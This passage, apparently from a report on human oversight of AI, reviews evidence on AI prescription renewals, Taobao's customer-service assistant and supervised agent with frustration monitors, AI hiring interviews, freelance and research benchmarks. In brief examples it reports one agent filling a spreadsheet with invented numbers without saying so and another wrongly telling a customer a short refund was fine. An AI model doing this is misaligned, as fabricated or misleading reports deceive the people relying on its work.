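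In those months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and, according to TechTarget, escalated the other 28 percent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommendations. At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and without review, about 65 renewals that a physician would have decided differently would go through.

How bad that would be depends on what the disagreements were about. A physician might have preferred a shorter renewal, or might have stopped a dangerous one. Physicians also disagree with each other, and without knowing how often, it is hard to say whether 91 percent is good. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

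*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the board wants the programme stopped. It is still an open question what patient information the AI should be required to have before it renews a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the health record kept by the patient's regular doctor. This matters for human review too, because if a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, a physician who sees only the conversation with the AI is no more likely to catch the omission than the AI was.

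## Taking over from AI in customer service and hiring

A worker who takes over a customer service chat from an AI has much less time than a physician reviewing a prescription. The customer is waiting for a reply and may already be annoyed after explaining the problem to a machine. Some of the best evidence on this kind of work comes from two randomised experiments in 2024 at Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. One gave service workers an AI assistant, and the other had them supervise an AI agent that talked to customers directly.

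### An assistant for new workers

Taobao's customers first deal with a simple chatbot, and those it cannot help can ask for a person. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 of the workers who take these requests, all with less than a year in the job. The workers handled returns, refunds, repairs and similar problems. A randomly chosen 2,895 of them had an AI assistant for four weeks from late January 2024. Early in a chat, the assistant proposed a diagnosis and a solution, both as ready-written messages. Only the worker saw these drafts, and could send them with one click, edit them or ignore them.

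Workers with access to the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9 percent faster and finished chats 1.1 percent sooner. Their ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The effects are small partly because workers used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats, and 18 percent of workers never used one. Ni and colleagues estimate that, for workers who took up the assistant, using it in every chat instead of none would cut chat time by about 4 percent and raise ratings by 0.18 points.

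Customers were just as likely with the assistant as without it to come back about the same problem within three days, which happened after 38 percent of chats. The assistant could help a worker explain sooner and more clearly why a customer would not get a refund, but it did not change Taobao's rules on what workers may offer.

The effects varied widely between workers. Ni and colleagues sorted them into five equal groups by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest group but reduced them by 0.28 in the highest, where repeat contacts also rose by about one percentage point. The highest-rated workers used the assistant least, so they probably weren't relying on it too much. Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted how these workers handled several customers at once. When they used it, they spent over a quarter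 more time away from each chat replying to other customers, though this estimate is imprecise. More customers also came back within ten minutes.

Some of the contrast between the groups may also be a statistical artefact. Workers with the worst ratings one month tend to do better the next, and those with the best tend to do worse, with or without AI. A comparison with equally rated workers who had no assistant should remove this effect. But the estimated gain for the lowest group is almost identical to the raw rise in its ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98. That would mean similar workers without the assistant hardly improved, which would be surprising. The true gain for the lowest group and loss for the highest may therefore both be smaller than estimated.

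An earlier study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), also found that weaker workers gained the most. It examined an AI assistant for people giving technical support to businesses. According to Ni and colleagues, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour, especially for less skilled and less experienced workers, with little average change in customer satisfaction or the share of problems solved. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' evidence suggests that the assistant spread the best workers' practices to the others, so the best workers would have had little to learn from it. Experienced developers likewise gained less than newcomers from autocomplete.

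### An agent with a supervisor

A few months later, Taobao tried an agent that wrote to customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment with 647 workers. The data covered 680,676 chats from August 2024, including two weeks before the agent started. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly selected workers supervised the agent on some chats and handled the rest themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without it.

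Taobao judged a chat suitable for the agent if it concerned a standard problem, and fewer than one in ten qualified. It labelled the control group's chats the same way, so the researchers could compare suitable chats in both groups. When the agent handled a chat, it used the customer's order and earlier messages to identify the problem, asked clarifying questions and then followed Taobao's standard procedure.

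A designated worker could watch each chat and take over at any time. Because workers usually had about three chats open and could not watch everything, two automated monitors also checked the conversation. One looked for requests beyond the agent's abilities, and the other for signs that the customer was frustrated or doubted the service. Either could escalate the chat to the worker, who then finished it.

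On suitable chats, average duration fell by 16.8 percent, but ratings fell by 0.412 points. Repeat contacts within seven days did not rise significantly in the main analysis, but they rose by 2.5 percentage points when Wang and colleagues grouped the chats by hour instead of by day. The agent may therefore have left a few more problems unsolved.

Across all of a worker's chats, including those the agent never handled, duration fell by 3.2 percent, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. If each chat ends 3.2 percent sooner, a worker who always has three open can finish about 3.3 percent more in a shift. The gain is modest, as one would expect when the agent took so few of the chats.

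Wang and colleagues then divided 11,069 chats that the agent had started into four groups, depending on whether and how a worker took over. They matched each chat with a similar one that a control worker had handled from the start. The table shows the differences.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contact within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
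| Emotional escalation | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 points lower | 6.0 percentage points higher |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 points lower | 3.2 percentage points lower (weak evidence) |
| No escalation | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 points lower | No clear change |

The reductions in duration given here differ from those in the paper because Wang and colleagues read differences in logarithms as percentages. This matters little for small effects but exaggerates large reductions. Corrected, the reduction for chats with no escalation is 48 percent instead of 64.6, and the overall reduction is 15.5 percent instead of 16.8.

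The AI agent finished only about a third of its chats alone, and the time saved came from those. When a person took over, the chat took longer than if a person had handled it throughout. After technical escalations, this extra time was the only measurable drawback. Those customers were about as satisfied as customers who had dealt with a person from the start, and no more likely to contact support again.

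In one example from the paper, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no problem with it. When the customer kept asking about the money, a worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee and arranged to pay the rest.

In chats with no escalation, customers gave ratings 0.86 points lower than customers who had dealt with a person. This loss is harder to explain, because these chats should have been the agent's best and their customers did not come back more often. Wang and colleagues think the agent's communication style is the likely reason. Weighted by the number of chats, this group accounts for about two-thirds of the overall loss in ratings, while emotional escalations account for less than a fifth. Most of the loss would therefore have remained even if every takeover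 had been perfect.

### Why late takeovers failed

Emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat, when the customer was already quite unhappy. Technical escalations and unprompted takeovers happened much earlier. A worker who stepped in late had to solve the original problem and make up for the time the customer had wasted with the agent.

Workers also put in less effort after an emotional escalation. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about ten after other takeovers, and replied slightly more slowly. A language model rated their messages as equally sympathetic, but with less initiative and fewer concrete solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw little hope of rescuing these chats and gave up, which psychologists call learned helplessness.

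Pay may have contributed. For chats unsuitable for the agent, Taobao multiplied workers' pay by a quality bonus. Suitable chats paid by volume, whether the agent or the worker resolved them, and the paper describes no such bonus for them. This gave workers handling both kinds of chat at once a reason to neglect an angry customer in a suitable chat. Pay cannot be the whole explanation, because workers made more effort after technical escalations, which apparently paid the same.

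The experiment did not vary when takeovers happened, so the evidence that earlier ones work better is only suggestive. Wang and colleagues matched chats partly on the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, but customers in the emotional group, by definition, became frustrated later. Some of them would have been frustrated with a human worker too, and matching on the first message cannot correct for that. Workers may also have stepped in unprompted mainly when they thought they could still help.

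Still, the explanation is plausible. Taobao could make the frustration monitor more sensitive so that workers step in sooner. But this would also interrupt some chats that the agent could have finished quickly alone, which would lose some of the time saved.

### Why the workers' other chats improved

The supervising workers did slightly better on the chats they handled without the agent, which ended 1.8 percent sooner and received ratings 0.09 points higher. Workers switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to other customers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent took over some routine work and left workers more attention for cases that needed judgement. The quality bonus gave workers another reason to concentrate on these chats.

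The improvement was small, but these chats made up 94 percent of the total, so average ratings across all chats did not fall despite the large drop on those the agent handled.

This gives a company some reason to have the same people supervise AI agents and serve customers directly. Full-time supervisors might notice a frustrated customer sooner, but they would lose practice at ordinary service, as Bainbridge's plant operators did with manual control. They would also spend their days dealing with angry customers. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Lu, a co-author of both Taobao studies, says such workers would need extra training, incentives and recognition.

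Lu also says the technology is still far from fully automating customer service. The experiment is weak evidence for that today, because the agent dates from mid-2024 and current models are much more capable. A newer agent would probably need fewer technical takeovers, but customers might still rate it lower than they would a person, since ratings fell even when the 2024 agent finished the job.

In the two Taobao experiments, ratings rose with the assistant and fell with the supervised agent, but the experiments differed too much to show that the assistant is better. The assistant helped new workers with returns and other after-sales problems. The agent took only standard cases, more than half of them about payments, and not all of its supervisors were new. The studies also counted repeat contacts over different periods, three days for the assistant and seven for the agent. Neither system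 clearly reduced repeat contacts, perhaps because both worked within Taobao's existing procedures.

### Klarna and other companies

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, made a much larger change without an experiment. According to its early 2024 announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, an AI system from OpenAI handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, which Klarna equated to the work of 700 full-time employees. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with the AI as with human agents, made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries, and got their problem solved in under two minutes instead of 11. The time difference could partly reflect which problems the AI received.

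In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and promised to invest in human support. But Klarna told Fortune (2025) that it was still "AI-first". It was not replacing employees who left, except with freelance customer service workers. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, these freelancers could work remotely, and Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand people Klarna used through outside contractors. He also said customers should always be able to reach a person.

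Klarna evidently made human help easier to get while giving the AI more work, so Tuck School of Business's description of this as scaling down the AI seems too strong. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the AI was doing the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

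The reported drop in quality is hard to reconcile with the equal satisfaction scores of 2024. Average scores may have hidden poor service for customers with unusual problems, or service may have worsened later. Klarna's public figures don't show which happened.

Newer company figures can be even harder to interpret. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports a large saving in case handling time at the cosmetics company. At least part of it came from a tool for human advisers, who once had to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code and can now type a request. Shoppers at two L’Oréal brands can also track orders and get answers from AI, but the 64 percent figure does not measure how well that works without a person. Taobao's escalation figure is better evidence on agents resolving cases alone. A third of its suitable chats had no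 escalation, though a worker could still have stepped in.

### AI interviews and human hiring decisions

An employer can also let AI conduct an entire conversation and then have a person act on it. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service workers in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. The remaining 13,396 could choose between the two, and 78 percent of those who made a choice picked the AI.

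The voice agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and began by telling applicants that it was an AI. Applicants then took a test of their language and analytical skills. In every case, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer. The table compares applicants whom the firm assigned directly to one kind of interviewer.

| Outcome, as a share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
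|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. They also surprised the firm's recruiters. Of those recruiters, 48 percent had predicted that retention would be lower after AI interviews, and only 13 percent had predicted that it would be higher.

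The extra hires do not seem to have been worse, as they might have been if recruiters had made more offers by becoming less demanding. Of those who started work, about 82 percent were still there a month later, whether an AI or a human had interviewed them. Among everyone who accepted an offer, those interviewed by an AI were 6 percent more likely to stay, because more of them went on to start work. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* mistakenly applies that figure only to people who started. The revised paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), adds that the hired workers were no less productive.

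The AI's interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for recruiters, who more often ended an interview early because an applicant did not meet a requirement. Recruiters gave the AI's interviews higher scores but relied more on the language test when deciding on those applicants. Applicants refused to keep talking to an AI in 5 percent of its interviews, and the system broke down in 7 percent.

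However, some of the improvement may come from separating interviewing from deciding, rather than from the AI. Recruiters who interviewed applicants also judged them, but those judging the AI's interviewees had never spoken to them. A group in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided would have shown how much the separation contributed.

In the terms used for other agents, the voice agent was unattended but not fully autonomous, because recruiters had to approve every hire. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, considers the experiment unusually direct evidence but notes that recruiters kept the authority to hire. The results show that AI can gather the information for a hiring decision at least as well as these recruiters did, but not whether it would have made better or worse decisions, because recruiters made the decisions in every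 group.

Leaving the decision to people also slowed the process. Among people who applied remotely and eventually started work, the median wait for an interview was 0.32 days with the AI and 0.51 with a recruiter. But as with agents' pull requests, the delay came at the human review, and the time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 after a human one. The median time from application to starting work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

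The AI might still save money. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview by a recruiter costs about $2.48 in a low-wage country and $6.37 in a high-wage one, compared with $1.30 to $3.03 for an AI interview. These rough estimates don't come from the firm's accounts and cover only interviewing, so any extra time recruiters spend on reviews would reduce the saving.

Applicants did not seem to mind being interviewed by the AI. They accepted offers at a similar rate to applicants interviewed by recruiters and were about equally willing to recommend the firm, though only 14 percent of those invited completed the survey. They found the AI less natural to talk to, but 3.3 percent of them reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 percent of those interviewed by recruiters.

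Jabarian, who became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm after the study, told Chicago Booth that current voice AI is probably best suited to structured interviews for large numbers of similar jobs. Persuading people may be harder for it. Jabarian and Henkel cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues on debt collection calls, in which AI callers were less effective than people.

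## Dividing office and freelance work between people and agents

At Taobao, people took over when the agent ran into trouble. An organisation can also decide in advance which steps of a job go to a person and which to an agent. Suppose the online shop wants a report on last year's refunds. An employee could find the right files and look through customers' photographs of damaged goods, while an agent does the calculations and drafts the text. Or the shop could give the agent the whole job. In a third arrangement, an employee approves the agent's plan and the agent then does all the steps.

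Hardly any of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis tested dividing a job between people and AI according to their strengths. Newer studies of office and freelance work come closer to testing this, but nearly all of them lack a result for the person alone, the agent alone or both.

### People and agents on the same 16 tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared people with agents on 16 computer tasks, such as checking attendance records, matching invoices and designing a logo. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all. They also gave every task to four agent set-ups: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands with two different models. People scored 84.6 percent on average on automated checks, and agents scored 47.3 percent.

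On tasks that both freelancers and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 percent less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with the other. However, the agents' work needed careful checking, and these figures leave out the cost of that. One agent could not read a set of photographed bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible invented numbers and did not mention the problem. Another had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, and searched for reports online instead.

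The freelancers could use AI themselves. Those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3 percent faster than those who used none. Those who relied on it for the whole task were 17.7 percent slower, partly because they had to check and debug what it produced. This is weak evidence for dividing the work because it rests on very few people. Only about a quarter of the 48 freelancers used AI, and three-quarters of those used it for particular steps, which leaves about nine people in the faster group and three in the slower one. They also chose how to use it. Wang and colleagues suggest that less expert workers were more likely to hand over everything, so the slowdown may partly reflect the lower expertise of those three people.

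### The 68.7 percent gain from teaming

The widely quoted claim that teaming a person with an agent makes work 68.7 percent faster comes from a small demonstration in the same paper, on data analysis tasks that Manus had failed. In the example shown, Manus could not navigate the folders to the files it needed. A person then collected the files, and Manus did the analysis correctly, 68.7 percent faster than a person working alone.

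The paper illustrates one such run and does not give the number of tasks, which cannot be more than four because the study had only four data analysis tasks. Across all the agents, 12.5 percent of data analysis attempts got stuck finding files, which would be two of 16 runs. The figure may therefore rest on one or two tasks. The researchers also knew where Manus had failed when they decided which step to give to a person, whereas a manager dividing up a new job has to guess. The demonstration shows that a little human help at the right step can rescue a job, but it provides almost no evidence about the average gain.

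Wang and colleagues propose that agents should take the steps a program can do reliably, such as cleaning up a spreadsheet, and people should take those that depend on seeing, such as reading bills. Their results only partly fit this rule. Agents did worst on engineering, the most programmable work, scoring 25 percent compared with 91.7 percent for people. Much of the trouble came from setting up and accessing the necessary software rather than from writing code. The best division will also change as models get better at reading images and operating programs.

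### An AI partner or a human one

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran a far larger experiment, randomly assigning 2,234 people to make online advertisements for a think tank's annual report with either another participant or an AI agent. Each team had 40 minutes in a shared workspace with a chat window. The agent ran on GPT-4o. Like a human partner, it could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an advertisement.

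People with an AI partner submitted 50 percent more advertisements each than people with a human partner. A human pair still produced about a third more in total than one person with an agent, because it has two workers. Independent raters scored the text from human–AI teams 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media site X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or how long readers spent on the report.

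The experiment is good evidence that this agent could partly replace a human partner, but it can't show whether a person and the agent together do better than the agent alone, because the agent never worked alone. No person worked alone either. Both partners in a human pair had to confirm each submission, which must have taken time, so a person working alone might also have produced more than each member of a human pair.

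The way people worked with the agent hints at a sensible division, in which the agent writes the text and the person picks the image. People working with the agent sent 56 percent more messages than people in human pairs and made 73 percent fewer edits to the text themselves. Those who left more of the writing to the agent got better-rated text, but not significantly better images. However, Ju and Aral did not assign anyone to divide the work this way, and people who delegate more may differ in other respects. The human–AI teams' advertisements also resembled one another more, which is a drawback for a company that wants variety. The experiment dates from October 2024, so agents may have improved with images since.

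### Expert feedback on failed jobs

A person can also step in after the agent has tried the whole job. Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, tested this on 322 simple jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to complete (Yi, Liu and colleagues, *UpBench*, 2025). Expert freelancers turned each job into a checklist of 5 to 20 requirements. An agent attempted the job, and a human expert marked the result against the checklist and explained what was wrong. The agent then tried again. A job counted as complete only if it met every requirement marked critical or important.

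| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

Upwork's *Human+Agent Productivity Index* advertises an increase of "up to 70%" in job completion, which is GPT-5's relative gain. In absolute terms, GPT-5 completed 14 more jobs in every 100 and still left about two-thirds incomplete.

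Some of the gain may have come from having a second attempt. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they never let the agents retry without feedback, so they cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of retrying. The experts also based their feedback on the checklist they would use to score the next attempt, so the agents learned exactly what they would be scored on. The agents had no access to the web, although one of Upwork's sample jobs was to copy a list of bank branches from a website. With ordinary tools, the same models would probably have completed more jobs alone.

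Each round of feedback also typically took an expert about 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *Upwork Says AI Works Best With Humans*. GPT-5 completed 19 percent of the failed jobs it retried, so each extra completed job required about 105 minutes of feedback. Yi and colleagues give a general rule that human help is worth paying for if the value of the job exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra chance of success. If an expert charged $30 an hour, 20 minutes would cost $10, and $10 divided by 0.19 is about $53. Most of the jobs paid between $10 and $200, so at that rate feedback would be worth paying for on many of them, but on the cheapest it would cost more than the job was worth.

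Upwork has an interest in the result. It makes money from people's freelance work, it employs all of the paper's authors, and it says it believes in "human augmentation, not replacement". But several of its choices favoured the agents. It deliberately excluded complex jobs, and it says simple ones make up less than 6 percent of the value of the services sold on its site. The checklists also left out tone and style, so a "complete" job might still have disappointed a client. The company's interest shows mainly in its choice of headline figure. The lack of a retry without feedback is a more serious weakness.

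### Experts free to use agents

Upwork's experts could only comment on the agent's work. For *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 experts who could do as much of the work as they liked and use agents for the rest. The 100 tasks involved finding and combining information in folders that held thousands of files. One task was to write a market strategy using nine files about products, customers and deliveries.

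The experts met 80.7 percent of the requirements, compared with about 60 percent for the best agent working alone. The agents mostly failed by leaving out important information or by reasoning wrongly about what they found. They could also pick an outdated file because they didn't recognise the current version. Their scores fell as the tasks got harder, while the experts' held up fairly well.

This comparison does include an agent-alone result, and the gap of about 20 percentage points is large. It supports keeping a person involved in such work, at least with the models available when Tang and colleagues ran the test. However, they did not report how the experts would have done without agents, or how the experts and agents divided the work. An expert who did nearly everything by hand would still count as part of a human–agent team. They also did not report how long each task took, so it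 is unclear how much time the extra quality required.

### Whole projects without help

The *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures how often an agent can complete a freelance project from start to finish. According to Epoch AI, the index has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 per project. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with the one a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

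When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1 percent. The rise came from newer models and also from changes in how the agents were run. They now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the money ran out.

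Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on about five projects in six. A person might have been able to fix some of those results quickly, but the index gives no credit for that. It also has no setting in which a person helps, so it measures only unattended work and does not show what a better division of work between people and agents would achieve.

AI judges can overestimate how much work agents can automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall automation rate for earlier models matched that of human evaluators. On two newer models, the judge put the rate at 17.9 percent instead of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, and 18.8 percent instead of 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to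 open the model to find this out. Workspace-Bench also relied on an AI judge, so its scores may be less reliable than human ones.

### Trying the model first

OpenAI's *GDPval*, which Patwardhan and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks come with the files needed, and most call for a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6 percent of cases. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

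These scores are much higher than those on the Remote Labor Index, probably because the tasks are shorter and seldom require specialised design software. Both benchmarks supply work that is already well defined, so Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole profession's work. Someone still has to work out what the client needs and put the brief together.

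GDPval also offers an estimate of what a company would save if an expert let the model try each task first, checked the result, and did the task over if it wasn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the time to review its work, *H* is the time the expert would need to do the task, and *w* is the share of results that are good enough. Experts needed 404 minutes per task on average and 109 minutes to review one. For GPT-5, *w* was about 0.39.

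| Way of working | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 404 minutes | $361 |
| GPT-5 alone, with no review | Under 5 minutes | Under $1 |
| Try GPT-5 once, then do the task if necessary | About 360 minutes | About $307 |
| Try GPT-5 again until the result is good enough | About 291 minutes | About $222 |

GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the expert, but trying it once before turning to the expert reduced the average time per task by only about 11 percent. This was because reviewing the model's work took more than a quarter as long as doing the task, and the expert still had to do 61 percent of the tasks. Trying the model first saves time only if its success rate, *w*, is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, the model's time plus the review time, divided by the expert's time for the task. That threshold is 28 percent here. With GPT-5.2's success rate and the same review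 time, the average would fall to about 230 minutes. With a perfect model and the same review time, it would still be about 110 minutes.

Nobody measured experts working this way, so these figures are calculated from averages. The calculations assume that reviewers always recognise a bad result, which the reviewers of code and web research described earlier often failed to do. They also assume that a repair takes as long as starting again, which is pessimistic because an expert could often keep much of the model's draft.

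The same rule applies to the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects, so trying it first on a 25-hour project would save a professional time only if setting up the job and checking the result took less than about four hours. That may be plenty for a floor plan. But the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, and 15.8 percent of the average price of $580 is only about $92. A run that used its whole budget would therefore cost more than it could be expected to save, even without counting the time spent checking the result.

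## Human-guided and autonomous scientific research

A freelance client can usually check a finished job against the brief, but a researcher often has no known answer to check a result against. A failed experiment may mean that the idea was wrong, the test was too small or the code had a bug. An agent can try to work out which alone or with a person's guidance, and how much the guidance helps depends on the stage of the research.

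Suppose a researcher wonders whether newer image-recognition programs handle grainy pictures better than older ones. Choosing that question is the first stage. Designing the study means choosing which programs to compare, on which pictures and with how much grain. Running it means writing the code and training the programs, and analysing the results means deciding whether any difference is larger than chance would produce. Someone then writes the paper, and someone else checks whether its conclusions follow. Evidence so far suggests that agents need little help running experiments, and that people help most when the goal is unclear, the feedback is poor or no machine can check the result.

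### Papers written with and without feedback

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests an early research system on five questions, including the one about grainy pictures. A person supplies the question, and a group of AI agents reviews the literature, plans the study, runs the experiments and writes a paper. In autonomous mode, the agents go straight from one stage to the next. What the paper calls co-pilot mode is, despite its name, an approval-gated agent. The agents stop after each stage, and a researcher either lets them continue or sends them back with notes, for instance to include a technique they left out.

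The autonomous agents wrote 15 papers, using each of three OpenAI models to write one paper on each of five questions. Ten PhD students each reviewed three papers using the criteria of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In co-pilot mode, each researcher guided the agents through two papers and then scored the papers. Outside researchers also scored them.

| Papers | Who judged them | Average score out of 10 |
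|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | PhD students | 3.8 |
| Autonomous | AI reviewers | 6.1 |
| Guided | The researchers who guided them | 4.1 |
| Guided | Outside researchers | 4.4 |
| Accepted at NeurIPS 2024 | Conference reviewers | 5.9 |

Outside judges scored the guided papers about 0.6 points higher than the PhD students scored the autonomous ones. On separate four-point scales, technical quality rose by 0.75 and soundness by 0.48, but significance and contribution hardly changed. Feedback helped the agents carry out and present a study, but it didn't make the study more worthwhile. This is partly expected, since a person chose the question in both modes.

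The gain may not be reliable. The guided papers' averages are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests only four researchers took part. Different people judged the two sets of papers, and the researchers chose the topics for half of the guided papers themselves. A better model does not explain the gain, however, because the guided papers relied mainly on o1-mini, whose autonomous papers also averaged 3.8.

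The researchers rated the experiments in their guided papers at 2.4 out of five, while the PhD students gave o1-mini's autonomous experiments 3.2. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the lower score to the difficulty of getting the agents to follow a researcher's exact plan. The researchers may also have given lower scores because they noticed departures from their own plans that an outside reader would miss.

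The AI reviewers gave the autonomous agents little reason to improve their papers. The system used such reviews to decide whether a paper was finished, and the AI reviewers rated these papers higher on average than those NeurIPS accepts. An agent that relies on such lenient reviews will stop too early, however many rounds of revision it is allowed.

### Two unpublished questions

Agents had become far more capable by the summer of 2026, when *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested them on questions from two unpublished papers. In what the study calls a shadow evaluation, the original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as if reviewing for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues did not want to rely on ordinary peer review because it is so inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers,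 it found that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the one that gets in.

One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a certain kind of prediction model. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The authors gave the agent's papers two and one out of six, a "reject" and a "strong reject".

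| Stage | Who did it | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Original authors | Fixed in advance |
| Designing the study | Agent | Sensible first ideas, dropped after small tests |
| Running experiments | Agent | Completed without help, apart from one software bug |
| Analysing results | Agent | Broad conclusions from a few failed attempts |
| Writing | Agent, which people asked for a clearer version | Still hard to read, and over the page limit |
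| Checking | AI reviewers | Found many of the real flaws, which the agent did not fix |

The agents searched the literature, repaired faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this before seeing any results, nine had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents had trouble deciding what to do with their results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it had tried could work. It had shown only that its own few attempts had failed, and one of the original authors called its conclusion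 "a huge leap".

More feedback of the same kind would probably not have helped. AI reviewers read the drafts repeatedly, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later considered fatal, such as hand-picked test cases, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. A human supervisor might have told them which criticisms mattered and when to start again.

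Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether scientific guidance would have helped, because nobody gave either agent any. People stepped in only to fix a bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable paper. The experiment therefore shows where agents fail when they work alone, but it is only indirect evidence that guidance would have prevented those failures. More time or money probably would not have prevented them, since both agents left over half of their model budget unspent.

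The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's lead authors are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But some of the failures did not depend on the graders' taste. Both papers broke an explicit nine-page limit, and NeurIPS would have rejected them for that alone. A rerun of the Toronto question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, used more realistic data but otherwise failed in much the same way.

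A similar set-up with an older model had already built and released an iPhone app without help. An app has a clear test of success, which is whether it runs, but the agent has to interpret for itself what "a paper worth publishing" means.

### New methods and everyday research tasks

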